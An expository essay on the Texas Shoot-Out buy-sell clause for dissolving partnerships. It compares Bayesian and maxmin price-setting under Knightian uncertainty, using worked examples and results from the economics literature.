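# Maxmin and Bayesian price announcement under Knightian uncertainty

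## Naming a price without knowing the other side's valuation

Two partners each own half of a company and no longer want to run it together. Under a common kind of contract clause, one of them names a price for a half share, and the other must then either buy or sell at that price. The other's decision depends on what the company is worth to him, which the partner naming the price does not know. Decision theory offers her two main ways to choose. She can take the Bayesian approach, which is to settle on one probability distribution for his valuation and name the price with the highest expected payoff. Or she can make a maxmin choice, naming the price whose worst outcome is best without settling on one distribution. The two methods sometimes lead to the same price and sometimes to quite different ones.

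### The Texas Shoot-Out

Lawyers call the clause a Texas Shoot-Out, a shotgun provision or a Russian roulette agreement. Either partner may trigger it. The one who does becomes the divider and names a price p for one half of the company. The other partner, the chooser, then either pays p and owns the whole company or accepts p and leaves. The terms "divider" and "chooser" come from the old way of sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other picks a piece.

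The clause is attractive because the divider does not know whether she will end up buying or selling. If her price is too low, the chooser can gain by buying her out, and if it is too high, the chooser can gain by selling to her. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, quote the American judge Frank Easterbrook as saying that this risk "keeps the first mover honest". They also report a survey of real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had such clauses in their agreements, though 82 per cent rarely or never used them.

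*Crain v. Northern* (2026), decided by the Business Court of Texas, is a recent example of the clause in use. William Northern and Michael Crain each held 50 per cent of three property companies. In August 2024 Northern sent Crain a notice that priced Crain's half of one of them at $1 million. The contract gave Crain thirty days to choose between selling his half and buying Northern's on the same terms, and it treated silence as a decision to sell. Crain did not reply, and in January 2026 the court held that Northern could compel the sale. The contract calculated the price by multiplying a value for the whole company by the share being sold, so Northern's notice implied a company price of $2 million. Economists who model the shoot-out write p for the price of one half, which here is $1 million.

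Let x_C be the chooser's valuation, the amount of money that sole ownership of the company is worth to her. If she buys at price p, her payoff is x_C − p, and if she sells, it is p, so selling is better when x_C is below 2p. For example, suppose she values the company at $10 million. At a price of $4 million, she gets $6 million by buying and $4 million by selling, so she buys. At a price of $6 million, she gets $4 million by buying and $6 million by selling, so she sells. At exactly $5 million, she is indifferent. Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, assume that she sells in a tie, so she sells if x_C is at most 2p and buys otherwise. Van Essen and Wooders (2024), in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*, assume that she buys in a tie. The tie-breaking rule matters only if the divider assigns a positive probability to one exact valuation.

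This rule uses only the chooser's own valuation and the price. She doesn't need to know what the company is worth to the divider, how the divider arrived at the price, or what the price reveals about the divider's plans. She also gets at least half her valuation, because she takes the larger of x_C − p and p, which add up to x_C.

The argument requires valuations to be private, meaning that the company's worth to one partner does not depend on facts only the other knows. Only the divider then has to guess. Brooks and colleagues study partners for whom the assets have one common value, which only one partner has observed. An uninformed chooser would then have to look for clues to that value in the price, and the simple rule would fail her.

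### What the divider has to guess

The divider values the company at x_D. If the chooser sells, the divider pays p and keeps the company, so her payoff is x_D − p. If the chooser buys, the divider's payoff is p. The chooser sells exactly when x_C, the chooser's valuation, is at most 2p, so the divider needs to know how likely that is.

A cumulative distribution function F gives, for every amount x, the probability F(x) that the valuation is x or less. Suppose the divider thinks the chooser's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, in millions of dollars. Then F(4) is 0.4 and F(6) is 0.6. If she names a price of 3, the chooser sells with probability F(6), or 60 per cent. The median is the valuation at which F equals one half, which here is 5. The distribution the divider holds before naming her price is called her prior.

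One prior can be clearly more optimistic than another about the chooser's valuation. A distribution G stochastically dominates F if G(x) is no larger than F(x) at every x, so that G never gives low valuations more probability than F does. Suppose G is uniform between 2 and 12. Then G(4) is 0.2, whereas F(4) was 0.4, and G(x) is also below F(x) across the rest of the range, except at the ends, where they are equal. Many pairs of distributions can't be ranked this way because their curves cross.

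A divider with a prior can calculate her expected payoff from any price. For example, suppose her valuation is 8 and she considers a price of 3. Under the prior F, the chooser sells with probability 0.6, leaving the divider with 8 − 3 = 5, and buys with probability 0.4, leaving the divider with 3. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2.

That calculation treats an average of 4.2 as being as good as 4.2 for certain, an attitude that economists call risk neutrality. A risk-averse person would accept somewhat less than the average in exchange for certainty. Theorists express this by passing each payoff through a utility function u that rises ever more slowly, and by averaging the utilities instead of the money. If u is the square root, the same gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × √5 + 0.4 × √3, about 2.03, which is also the utility of roughly 4.14 for certain. The divider would give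 up about 0.06, or $60,000, to be rid of the risk. In general the expected utility of a price p under the prior F is

u(x_D − p) × F(2p) + u(p) × (1 − F(2p)).

A divider who is risk-averse in this sense still knows the probabilities, or at least acts as though she does. She dislikes a 60–40 gamble but does not doubt that the odds are 60–40.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Economists have long asked whether someone in the divider's position can be expected to have such probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot. Some probabilities follow from the structure of the situation, as with a fair die, and others come from records of many similar cases, as with fire insurance. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because there are too few similar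 decisions to calculate a frequency. A partner's valuation of a particular company after the two have fallen out looks much like the factory case, because there is no record of past cases in which this person priced this firm.

Knight thought that people in such positions still form opinions, as the manufacturer does when he makes an estimate and has some degree of confidence in it. A Bayesian can reply that if people act on their opinions, perhaps we can infer probabilities from their choices, whether or not those probabilities are based on frequencies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this reply its standard form. He listed axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single prior. On this view, the divider has a prior if her choices satisfy the axioms, and Knight's distinction makes no difference to what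 she should do.

Daniel Ellsberg responded with an example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person wins $100 if she draws the colour named in the bet. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when the bet is on red, and the same people still prefer it when the bet is on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices, because the first choice implies that it is below one half and the second implies that it is above one half.

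Ellsberg put the example to colleagues and seminar audiences as a thought experiment and wanted considered answers. Some of the leading theorists of the day kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage, violated them and stood by their choice after reflection. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is also inconsistent with a single prior. Laboratory studies over the next two decades found that the majority pattern was common and systematic. This evidence shows that orderly, deliberate choice need not reveal a prior, though it does not prove that the pattern is wise. The Bayesian therefore cannot assume that every careful divider has a prior.

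Economists now say that someone faces Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when she cannot settle on one probability distribution, and they usually represent this uncertainty by a set of priors. Suppose the divider is unsure which of the two distributions used above is correct, F on the range from 0 to 10 or G on the range from 2 to 12. If she is willing to treat them as equally likely, she can average them into one prior, under which a price of 3 makes the chooser sell with probability one half. But if she has no basis for choosing the weights, her uncertainty is Knightian.

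### One prior, many priors, or none

A Bayesian divider names the price with the highest expected utility under her single prior. Bauch and Riedel's divider has a set of priors and follows maxmin expected utility, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. For each price, she finds the lowest expected utility under any prior in the set, then names the price for which this minimum is highest. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

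The risk-neutral divider in the earlier example has a valuation of 8 and is considering a price of 3, which is worth 4.2 to her under F. Under G the chooser sells with probability only 0.4, so the price is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. If F and G are the priors she entertains, she values the price at 3.8, the lower of the two values. She repeats the comparison for every other price, and the prior that gives the lowest value may differ from one price to another.

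The maxmin rule accounts for most people's choices in Ellsberg's bets. Suppose the chance of red in the unknown urn can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either color there then has a minimum expected payoff of $40. Either bet on the known urn has an expected payoff of $50, so the rule favors the known urn for both colors.

The maxmin rule is still severe, because a prior that the divider thinks barely credible counts as much as her best guess, so long as it is in the set. Ellsberg thought that many people act conservatively without expecting the worst. He proposed a weighted average of the expected utility under the best guess and the lowest expected utility over the set. With a weight of one quarter on the best guess F, the price of 3 would score 0.25 × 4.2 + 0.75 × 3.8 = 3.9. Bauch and Riedel concede that looking only at the worst case is a strong form of ambiguity aversion. But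 they argue that milder rules require extra information, such as a probability for each prior in the set, which a divider in the position they want to describe would hardly have. That defence seems fair when the divider has very little information, but weaker when she trusts some of her priors more than others.

The name maxmin also refers to an older idea that uses no probabilities. A maxmin action, or security strategy, is the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest. Van Essen and Wooders illustrate it with the division of a dollar. Someone who must cut the dollar in two and let another person choose a piece can guarantee herself 50 cents with an even cut, and no other cut guarantees as much. The shoot-out's counterpart to the even cut is the hedging price, which is half the divider's own valuation. By the maxmin standard, the price of 3 is worth only 3 to a divider with a valuation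 of 8, because the chooser might buy, however unlikely that is.

Ellsberg's urns show how much choosing the maxmin action can differ from maxmin expected utility. Each of his bets may pay nothing, so all have the same lowest payoff, and someone who looks only at lowest payoffs has no reason to prefer either urn. Maxmin expected utility does give her a reason, because it uses the known 50–50 odds in the first urn. The two approaches also make different assumptions about the other party. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the maxmin action to analyse zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and it makes sense to expect the most damaging reply. A chooser in a shoot-out picks the option that is better for herself, not the one that is worse for the divider, so her choice hurts the divider at some prices and helps at others. Under maxmin expected utility,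 the chooser still has this motive, and the pessimism is in the divider's beliefs about the chooser's valuation.

### Buyer or seller

Someone who offers a house for sale also names a price without knowing what the other party would pay, but she can only sell the house or keep it. If she values it at 8 and asks 9, at worst nobody buys and she keeps a house worth 8 to her. A divider who values the company at 8 and names 7, hoping to sell her half at a high price, succeeds only if the chooser values the company above 14. Otherwise the chooser sells, and the divider pays 7 for the other half, for a payoff of 1. A higher price helps the divider if the chooser decides to buy and hurts her if the chooser decides to sell.

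Brooks and colleagues use this difference to explain why partners so seldom trigger the clause. Suppose a company is worth nothing while the partners stay together and $2 to either of them alone. A partner who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can ask $1.90 for her half. The other does better to pay and gain 10 cents than to refuse and get nothing. If she names the same $1.90 in a shoot-out, the other sells to her, and she gains only 10 cents. Many contracts let the partners make ordinary offers first. When the Danish brewer Carlsberg wanted sole control of a Russian joint venture, it joined with Heineken to bid for its partner, Scottish & Newcastle, outright, and did not use the venture's shoot-out clause.

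## The price of a divider with a single prior

From here on, x stands for the divider's own valuation, since the chooser's valuation matters to her only through her prior F. In this notation, her expected utility from naming a price p is

u(x − p)F(2p) + u(p)(1 − F(2p)).

The first term covers the case where the chooser sells, and the second covers the case where the chooser buys. Raising the price changes the payoff in both cases and makes the chooser more likely to sell.

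Bauch and Riedel prove that twice the divider's best price always lies within the range of the chooser's possible valuations. If the valuation is at most $10 million, the chooser is certain to sell at $5 million, so naming $6 million would only cost the divider another million. If the valuation is at least $2 million, the chooser is certain to buy at any price below $1 million, so the divider would receive less by naming $500,000 than by naming $900,000.

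### A uniform prior

The simplest case is a risk-neutral divider with a uniform prior. Put valuations on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that the chooser's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. Then F(2p) is simply 2p for prices between 0 and one half, and the divider's expected payoff is

Suppose a divider values an item at x, with x between 0 and 1, and has a single prior under which the chooser's value is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The divider announces a price p of at most 1/2, and the chooser either takes the item and pays the divider p, or leaves the item to the divider and receives p. The chooser leaves the item if their value is below 2p, which happens with probability 2p. The divider's payoff is then x − p, and otherwise it is p. The divider's expected payoff is therefore (x − p) × 2p + p × (1 − 2p) = 2xp − 2p² + p − 2p² = (2x + 1)p − 4p², which is highest at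 p = (2x + 1)/8.

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2x + 1 − 8p. It is positive at low prices and negative at high ones, so the payoff is highest where the slope is zero:

p = x/4 + 1/8.

Van Essen and Wooders give the same formula. For four valuations it produces these prices:

| Divider's valuation x | Half her valuation | Price she names | Probability that the chooser sells |
|---|---|---|---|
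| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 70% |

The prices vary much less than the valuations. Even a divider who thinks the company is worthless names a price of 1/8, and one with the highest possible valuation names only 3/8.

The divider with a valuation of 0.1 sets a price of 0.15, which is more than the whole company is worth to her. She has a 70 per cent chance of receiving 0.15 because the chooser buys, and a 30 per cent chance of losing 0.05 because the chooser sells. On average she gets 0.09, whereas the hedging price would give her 0.05 for certain.

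In the earlier example, the divider had a valuation of 8 and a uniform prior between 0 and 10. On that scale, the formula gives a best price of 8/4 + 10/8 = 3.25, so the price of 3 was slightly too low. Naming 3.25 raises her expected payoff from 4.2 to 4.225.

### Why she departs from half her valuation

Suppose the divider has a valuation of 0.1 and raises her price from the hedging price of 0.05 to 0.06. Choosers with valuations above 0.12, who make up 88 per cent of the prior, buy at either price and now pay her 0.01 more, which adds 0.0088 to her expected payoff. Choosers with valuations up to 0.1 sell at either price, and she must pay them 0.01 more, which costs her 0.001 on average. The remaining 2 per cent, with valuations between 0.1 and 0.12, would buy at 0.05 but sell at 0.06. They leave her with 0.04 instead of 0.05, which costs her 0.0002 on average. Her expected payoff therefore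 rises by 0.0076.

The choosers who switch cost her so little because, near the hedging price, she hardly cares who buys. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) describes this as a second-order loss set against a first-order gain. Doubling a small change in price roughly doubles the gain but roughly quadruples the loss from switching, because twice as many choosers switch and each costs her about twice as much.

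This also explains why she stops at 0.15. If she raised the price to 0.16, she would collect 0.01 more from the 68 per cent of choosers who still buy and pay 0.01 more to the 30 per cent who were already selling. But another 2 per cent would switch from buying to selling, each turning a receipt of 0.15 into a loss of 0.06. These switches would cost her 0.0042 on average, slightly more than the 0.0038 she would gain from everyone else.

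By the same reasoning, a divider with a high valuation lowers her price. If her valuation is 0.9 and she sets a price of 0.45, she buys the other half with probability 0.9, so she gains more by lowering the price than by raising it. She lowers it to 0.35, where a further cut would save her less on the purchase than she would lose from having fewer sellers. Choosers with valuations between 0.7 and 0.9 now buy the company even though she values it more than they do, a misallocation that the hedging price would have avoided.

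### McAfee's result

The pattern in the table for the uniform prior is general. McAfee (1992), in *Amicable divorce*, proved that twice the best price lies between the divider's valuation and the median of her prior, and equals her valuation only when that valuation is the median. McAfee's "price" is for the whole company, which is 2p in the notation used here. In those terms, a divider whose valuation is below the median names a price higher than the company is worth to her, and one whose valuation is above the median names a lower price than it is worth to her.

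For a risk-neutral divider, the reason becomes clear after some rearranging. Her expected payoff from a price p is the same as

x/2 + (2p − x) × (½ − F(2p)).

The hedging price gives her x/2 for certain, so the product that follows is her expected gain or loss from naming a different price. The factor 2p − x is how much more she gets if the chooser buys than if the chooser sells. The factor ½ − F(2p) is positive when the chooser is more likely to buy than to sell. She expects to gain only if the two factors have the same sign, meaning the outcome she prefers is also the more likely one.

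Both factors are positive when 2p is above her valuation and below the median, and both are negative when 2p is below her valuation and above the median. At any other price she does no better than x/2. In the table's first row, for example, the factors are 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Their product is 0.04, which raises her payoff from the hedging level of 0.05 to 0.09. If her valuation equals the median, no price makes the product positive, so she names half her valuation, as a maxmin divider would.

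The same limits hold for a risk-averse divider. She will not swap a certain x/2 for a gamble that averages less, so she too rules out every price for which the product is negative. Van Essen and Wooders (2016), in *Dissolving a Partnership Dynamically*, note that McAfee worked out prices for partners with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. Bauch and Riedel extend the result to any smooth, increasing, concave utility function.

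Risk aversion can still change where the price falls within the limits. With the uniform prior and a valuation of 0.9, a risk-neutral divider names a price of 0.35. If her utility is the square root of her payoff, her best price is about 0.362. She gives up some expected payoff to narrow the gap between her two possible payoffs.

McAfee's result also implies that the price never falls as the divider's valuation rises, and under Bauch and Riedel's assumptions the price strictly rises. A chooser who knew the divider's prior and attitude to risk could therefore work out the divider's valuation from the price. Under the uniform prior, for instance, a price of 0.2 reveals a valuation of 0.3. With private valuations, however, this knowledge does not affect whether the chooser buys or sells.

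### When there is one best price

The limits do not determine which price between them is best. With a uniform prior, the divider can look for the one point where the slope of her payoff is zero. Under other priors the payoff may rise, dip and rise again, so theorists restrict the prior.

McAfee's restriction involves the density f, which measures how tightly the prior packs probability around each valuation. The chance that the chooser's valuation lies in a short interval around y is roughly f(y) times the length of the interval. The standard hazard-rate conditions require that neither of these expressions ever falls as y rises:

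y + F(y)/f(y) and y − (1 − F(y))/f(y).

Under the uniform prior they are 2y and 2y − 1, so both conditions hold. The name comes from the hazard rate, f(y)/(1 − F(y)), which is the density at y among choosers whose valuations are at least y.

De Frutos and Kittsteiner interpret the expressions as virtual valuations, which work like marginal cost and marginal revenue. To buy from one more seller, with valuation y, a buyer must pay that seller y and also pay more to every seller who would have accepted less, so F(y)/f(y) is added. To sell to one more buyer, a seller must lower the price for every buyer who would have paid more, so (1 − F(y))/f(y) is subtracted. A divider does both at once, because she buys from choosers with low valuations and sells to those with high ones.

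For a risk-neutral divider, the slope of the expected payoff at a price p, with y = 2p, is

f(y) × [2x − (y + F(y)/f(y)) − (y − (1 − F(y))/f(y))].

If neither expression in the round brackets ever falls as the price rises, the expression in the square brackets decreases steadily. The slope can then change from positive to negative only once, so the payoff has one peak.

The conditions rule out priors whose density changes too abruptly, because y + F(y)/f(y) falls only where the density rises very steeply, and y − (1 − F(y))/f(y) only where it drops very steeply. Bauch and Riedel show that triangular distributions satisfy both conditions, as does the part of the standard normal distribution between 0 and 1.

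Bauch and Riedel assume only that the expected payoff is strictly quasiconcave in the price, which here means that it rises to a single peak and then falls, with no flat stretch. They prove that the hazard-rate conditions guarantee this shape for every valuation the divider might have, but some priors that fail the conditions also produce it. One of their examples is the prior F(y) = √y on the range from 0 to 1, which puts so much probability near zero that the density falls too steeply to meet the conditions for valuations below 1/9. A risk-neutral divider's expected payoff still has only one peak. With a valuation of 0.1, she names a price of about 0.086. Twice that price is about 0.17, which lies between her valuation and the median of 0.25.

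Quasiconcavity excludes some priors that a sensible divider might hold. Suppose the chooser may have an investor who would make the company far more valuable to the chooser. The divider gives a probability of one third to valuations between 0 and 0.1 and two thirds to valuations between 0.9 and 1, spread evenly within each range, and the company is worth nothing to her. As she raises her price from zero, her expected payoff rises to about 0.019 at a price of 0.0375, falls to 0.017 at 0.05, and then rises to 0.15 at 0.45. If she looked only for a point where the slope is zero, she would choose 0.0375 and miss most of the payoff she could get at 0.45.

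McAfee's limits still hold here, since twice 0.45 is 0.9 and the median is 0.925. But the divider can no longer be sure that a price better than those near it is the best overall. Under priors like this, a small change in her valuation can also make the best price jump from one peak of her expected payoff to another.

### What she needs from the prior

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of valuations, but the divider uses only part of it. She needs to know whether her valuation is above or below the median, because that determines whether she should name more or less than half her valuation. She also needs the values of F between her valuation and the median, since the best price lies there.

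The rest of the prior has no effect on her price. Suppthe upper half of the uniform prior is stretched, so that valuations above the median are spread evenly between 0.5 and 5 instead of between 0.5 and 1. The average valuation triples, from 0.5 to 1.5, but a risk-neutral divider with a valuation of 0.1 still names 0.15, because the prior is unchanged between 0.1 and 0.5. The Bayesian method is therefore somewhat less demanding than it looks, since a divider with a low valuation can be quite unsure how high the chooser's valuation might go.

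The divider's price depends on more than the median of her prior. A triangular prior that peaks at 0.5 has the same median as the uniform prior but puts less probability on very low valuations. Under the triangular prior, a divider with a valuation of 0.1 names a price of about 0.162 instead of 0.15, because the chooser is less likely to have a valuation low enough to sell.

For a uniform prior with median m, the best price for a divider with valuation x is (x + m)/4, provided that twice this price, the midpoint between x and m, lies within the prior's range. For a given median, the price does not depend on how wide the range is.

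Bauch and Riedel find that shifting a uniform prior by ε moves the best price by ε/4 in the same direction. This follows from the formula because the median moves by ε, so the midpoint between the median and the divider's valuation moves by ε/2, and the price, which is half that midpoint, moves by ε/4. In the earlier example, G was the prior F moved up by 2, from the range 0 to 10 to the range 2 to 12. The divider with a valuation of 8 names 3.25 under F and 3.75 under G.

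Both of those prices are below half her valuation, because 8 is above both medians. For a divider with a valuation of 6, the choice of prior matters more. Under F the median is 5, so she expects to buy and names 2.75, which is less than half her valuation. Under G the median is 7, so she expects the chooser to buy her out and names 3.25, which is more than half. If she cannot decide between F and G, she does not know whether her price should be above or below 3.

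## The maxmin price and the two worst cases behind it

A divider with a valuation of 6 who cannot decide between F and G can avoid the decision by naming a price of exactly 3. If the chooser sells, the divider pays 3 for a company worth 6 to her, which leaves her with 3. If the chooser buys, she receives 3. Her payoff is 3 whatever the chooser does, so it is the same under F, G and any other prior.

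### Why half the valuation

The divider's two possible payoffs, x − p and p, always add up to x. Both equal x/2 when p = x/2, and at any other price one of them is below x/2.

For a divider with a valuation of 8, the hedging price is 4. Naming 5 would give her 5 if the chooser bought but only 3 if the chooser sold. Naming 3 would give her 5 if the chooser sold but only 3 if the chooser bought. In general, the lower of the two payoffs is

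x/2 − |p − x/2|.

Moving the price a dollar away from x/2, in either direction, lowers the worst outcome by a dollar, so half the valuation is the only maxmin price. Drawing a price at random would not help, because the chooser sees the price before deciding. The worst outcome at each price is still possible, and none of them is better than x/2.

Van Essen and Wooders call this strategy obvious and count that as part of the shoot-out's appeal. They prove that half the valuation is also the only maxmin choice in their symmetric version, in which both partners write down a price before a random draw picks the divider. A partner who writes more than half her valuation may have to buy at that price, and one who writes less may have to sell at it.

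The divider needs to know only her own valuation to find the hedging price. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that maxmin strategies in general depend only on a player's own payoffs, whereas equilibrium reasoning also requires knowing the other player's. In the shoot-out, the hedging price doesn't even depend on the divider's attitude to risk, because utility rises with money and so the price with the highest worst payoff also has the highest worst utility. Risk aversion changed the price of the Bayesian with a valuation of 0.9, but a maxmin divider with that valuation names 0.45 whatever her attitude to risk.

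In return for this safety, the divider gives up any chance of more than half. Hargreaves Heap and Seven distinguish the payoff a maxmin strategy guarantees from the payoff it actually brings, which may be higher because the other player need not choose the action that is worst for the player using it. At the hedging price, however, the divider gets exactly x/2 whatever happens, and only the chooser can do better. The divider still has no reason to envy the chooser, since she is indifferent between owning the company at that price and taking the money.

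### Security strategies

Van Essen and Wooders (2020), in *Dissolving a partnership securely*, work out maxmin strategies for the shoot-out and for two auctions that partners could use instead. They describe these security strategies as a natural starting point for someone who is unsure of the environment or unsure whether the others will play their equilibrium strategies, meaning strategies that are best replies to one another. In a shoot-out, uncertainty about the environment is mainly uncertainty about the chooser's valuation, and the chooser's equilibrium strategy is to take the better deal.

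Such strategies are also of practical interest, because someone who runs a procedure for splitting up a business has to explain it to the participants. In *Dissolving a Partnership Dynamically*, Van Essen and Wooders argue that it helps to give participants a simple strategy that is sure to do "not too badly". A Bayesian price is harder to recommend because it depends on a prior that a participant may not have.

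Half the valuation is also the safe bid in both auctions when there are two partners. In a K+1 auction, each partner bids for a half share, and the higher bidder buys at a price between the two bids. A partner who bids half her valuation pays at most that amount if she wins and receives at least that amount if she loses. In a compensation auction, the price rises from zero until one partner drops out, accepting the current price in return for her claim. A partner who plans to drop out at half her valuation either receives that amount or, if the other drops out first, buys for less.

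With three or more partners, a security strategy can become too cautious as the procedure continues. *Divide-and-Choose Games and the Shapley Value* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2026) gives an example in which one of three partners offers the other two a sum to share in return for their claims. At the outset, each partner can guarantee herself a third of her valuation. If the first partner offers nothing and the other two refuse, she leaves with nothing, and the other two play an ordinary shoot-out. Each can now guarantee herself half, so a strategy that still secures only a third is too cautious. Van Essen and Wooders therefore look for strategies that give the highest guarantee at every stage.

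This refinement makes no difference in a shoot-out between two partners. The divider acts only once, before she has learned anything. The chooser can be sure of half her valuation only by taking the better deal, so a chooser who cares only about her guarantee acts the same way as one who maximises her payoff.

In the 2026 paper, the maxmin payoff is the largest amount a player can guarantee with some strategy, whatever the other players' valuations and strategies. The divider can therefore justify the hedging price by worrying about either how the chooser will behave or what the company is worth to the chooser.

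### A hostile chooser

In the first worst case, the divider worries about the chooser's behaviour. Bauch and Riedel interpret the maxmin price as preparation for a chooser who always takes the action that hurts the divider most, whatever it costs her. If the divider values the company at 8 and names 3, a hostile chooser buys, even if the company is worth only 1 to her. She loses 2 by buying when she could have gained 3 by selling, so she gives up 5 to reduce the divider's payoff by 2.

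A divider who expects the chooser to pick whichever option is worse for her judges each price by the lower of her two payoffs, so she names the hedging price, x/2. A hostile buyer in an ordinary sale could refuse every price, but a chooser in a shoot-out has to buy or sell, and at x/2 the divider does equally well either way.

### A self-interested chooser with an unknown valuation

Suppose the divider trusts the chooser to take the better deal but knows nothing about the chooser's valuation. Under this full ignorance, the divider's set of priors contains every distribution on the possible valuations. She ranks prices by maxmin expected utility.

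At a price p below x/2, the divider gets p if the chooser buys and the larger amount x − p if the chooser sells. A self-interested chooser who values the company at more than 2p buys, because the action that is worse for the divider is more profitable for the chooser. Under full ignorance, one of the divider's priors puts probability 1 on a valuation above 2p, and under that prior the divider's expected utility is u(p). No prior can give her less, because her expected utility is always a weighted average of u(p) and u(x − p).

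If the price p is above x/2, the divider prefers that the chooser buy. A chooser who values the company at 2p or less sells, so a prior that puts probability 1 on such a valuation gives the divider u(x − p), the least she can get under any prior.

For each price, the lowest expected utility is therefore the utility of the lower payoff, which is also what a hostile chooser would leave her. Bauch and Riedel conclude that the two cases lead to the same price but differ in philosophy. In one, the opponent is malicious whatever her valuation, while in the other the pessimism concerns only the valuation.

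The belief that the chooser values the company exactly as the divider does is a worst case for the divider at every price other than x/2, where x is her valuation. At x/2, all beliefs give her the same payoff. If she values the company at 8 and names a price of 3, a chooser with the same valuation gets 5 by buying and 3 by selling, so the chooser buys and the divider gets 3. If she names 5, the same chooser sells, and the divider again gets 3. Many other beliefs are equally bad for her at a particular price. At a price of 3, for example, any belief that the chooser's valuation is certainly above 6 also gives her 3.

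Equal valuations harm the divider so much because the partners have nothing to gain from giving the company to one of them instead of the other. Their payoffs add up to x if the divider ends up with the company and to x_C if the chooser does. When the two valuations are equal, the total is the same either way, so anything the chooser gains comes at the divider's expense. A self-interested chooser then acts just as a hostile one would. The shoot-out is in effect one of the zero-sum games for which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the maxmin action. It also resembles dividing a dollar between two people who value each cent equally.

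### When the divider knows a range

The two justifications can lead to different prices once the divider knows something about the chooser's valuation. Suppose the divider is sure that it lies between a and b but has no idea how likely the values in between are. This information doesn't help against a hostile chooser, whose decision does not depend on her own valuation, so the divider still names x/2.

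If she trusts the chooser to be self-interested, she considers only distributions on the interval from a to b. Bauch and Riedel show that this changes her price only if her own valuation lies outside the interval. If x is between a and b, the chooser may still value the company exactly as she does, so she names x/2.

If x is above b, the divider values the company more than any chooser she considers possible, so she wants to buy as cheaply as she can. At b/2 every possible chooser sells, given Bauch and Riedel's assumption that a chooser sells in a tie. A higher price would only make her pay more, and at a lower price a chooser with a valuation close to b would buy instead. The divider therefore names b/2 and is sure of x − b/2.

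If x is below a, the divider wants to sell for as much as possible. Every possible chooser buys at any price below a/2, but at exactly a/2 a chooser with valuation a is indifferent and sells. The divider therefore names a price just under a/2. No best price exists, because she can always go a little closer to a/2, but in practice she can stop one cent short. If the chooser bought when indifferent, a/2 would be safe, but a divider with a valuation above b would face the same problem at b/2 and have to name slightly more.

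Suppose the divider knows that the chooser's valuation is between $6 million and $10 million. The table gives the divider's prices and payoffs, in millions of dollars, for three valuations of her own. For her lowest valuation, it uses 2.99 as the price just under 3.

| Divider's valuation | Price against a hostile chooser | Her payoff | Price against a self-interested chooser | Her payoff | Her payoff at that price if the chooser is hostile after all |
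|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A divider with a valuation of 12 who prepares for a hostile chooser names 6. Every self-interested chooser in the range would sell to her at 6, but they would all sell at 5 too, so the extra million she pays protects her only against hostility. No Bayesian with a prior on this range would name 6. If the chooser is in fact self-interested, preparing for hostility lowers the divider's guaranteed payoff by (x − b)/2 when her valuation x is above b, and by almost (a − x)/2 when it is below a.

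The maxmin price depends on where the interval lies, not on how wide it is. If a divider with a valuation of 8 learns that the chooser's valuation is between 7.9 and 8.1, she still names 4. If she learns only that it is between 8.5 and 20, she raises her price to just under 4.25. The second interval is less precise, but it rules out the possibility that the chooser's valuation equals hers, so she knows that she should sell.

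Most partners will not have such firm bounds. They may think very high valuations are unlikely without ruling them out. Bauch and Riedel use distribution bands to describe this partial knowledge.

### How plausible are the worst cases?

It seems unlikely that a chooser would give up 5 to make the divider lose 2. Bauch and Riedel say that the maxmin solution rests on "extreme behavioral assumptions", and this criticism seems right if the divider is meant to predict what the chooser will do.

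Mass (2020), in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, proposes a way for a player to be cautious without expecting her opponent to act against his own interests. She first rules out every action that a rational opponent would never take, given that the opponent also expects rational play. She then looks for her action with the best worst case. Mass illustrates the rule with a sender who leaves a package at A, B or C and a receiver who decides where to send drivers. Each earns, say, 10 if a driver collects the package. Sending a driver costs the receiver 1 for A or B but 12 for C.

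If the receiver considers every possible action by the sender, she is afraid to send drivers to both A and B, because she would lose 2 if the package were at C. With one driver, she can lose only 1. But a trip to C costs more than the package is worth, so a rational receiver never sends a driver there. The sender can work this out and has no reason to leave the package at C. Once the receiver rules out C, she can earn 8 for certain by sending drivers to both A and B, so considering irrational actions by the sender had led her to a poor choice.

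Mass's first step rules out the hostile chooser in the shoot-out, because the chooser has already seen the price and can rationally only take the better deal. Mass also assumes that the players know the distribution of valuations. A divider who knows it names the Bayesian price, since she is uncertain only about the chooser's valuation and knows its probabilities. If she is fully ignorant of the distribution, however, her worst case is a self-interested chooser with a valuation that is bad for her. She still names half her own valuation unless she knows that the chooser's valuation lies in a range that excludes hers. The objection to self-harm therefore removes only one of the two arguments for the hedging price.

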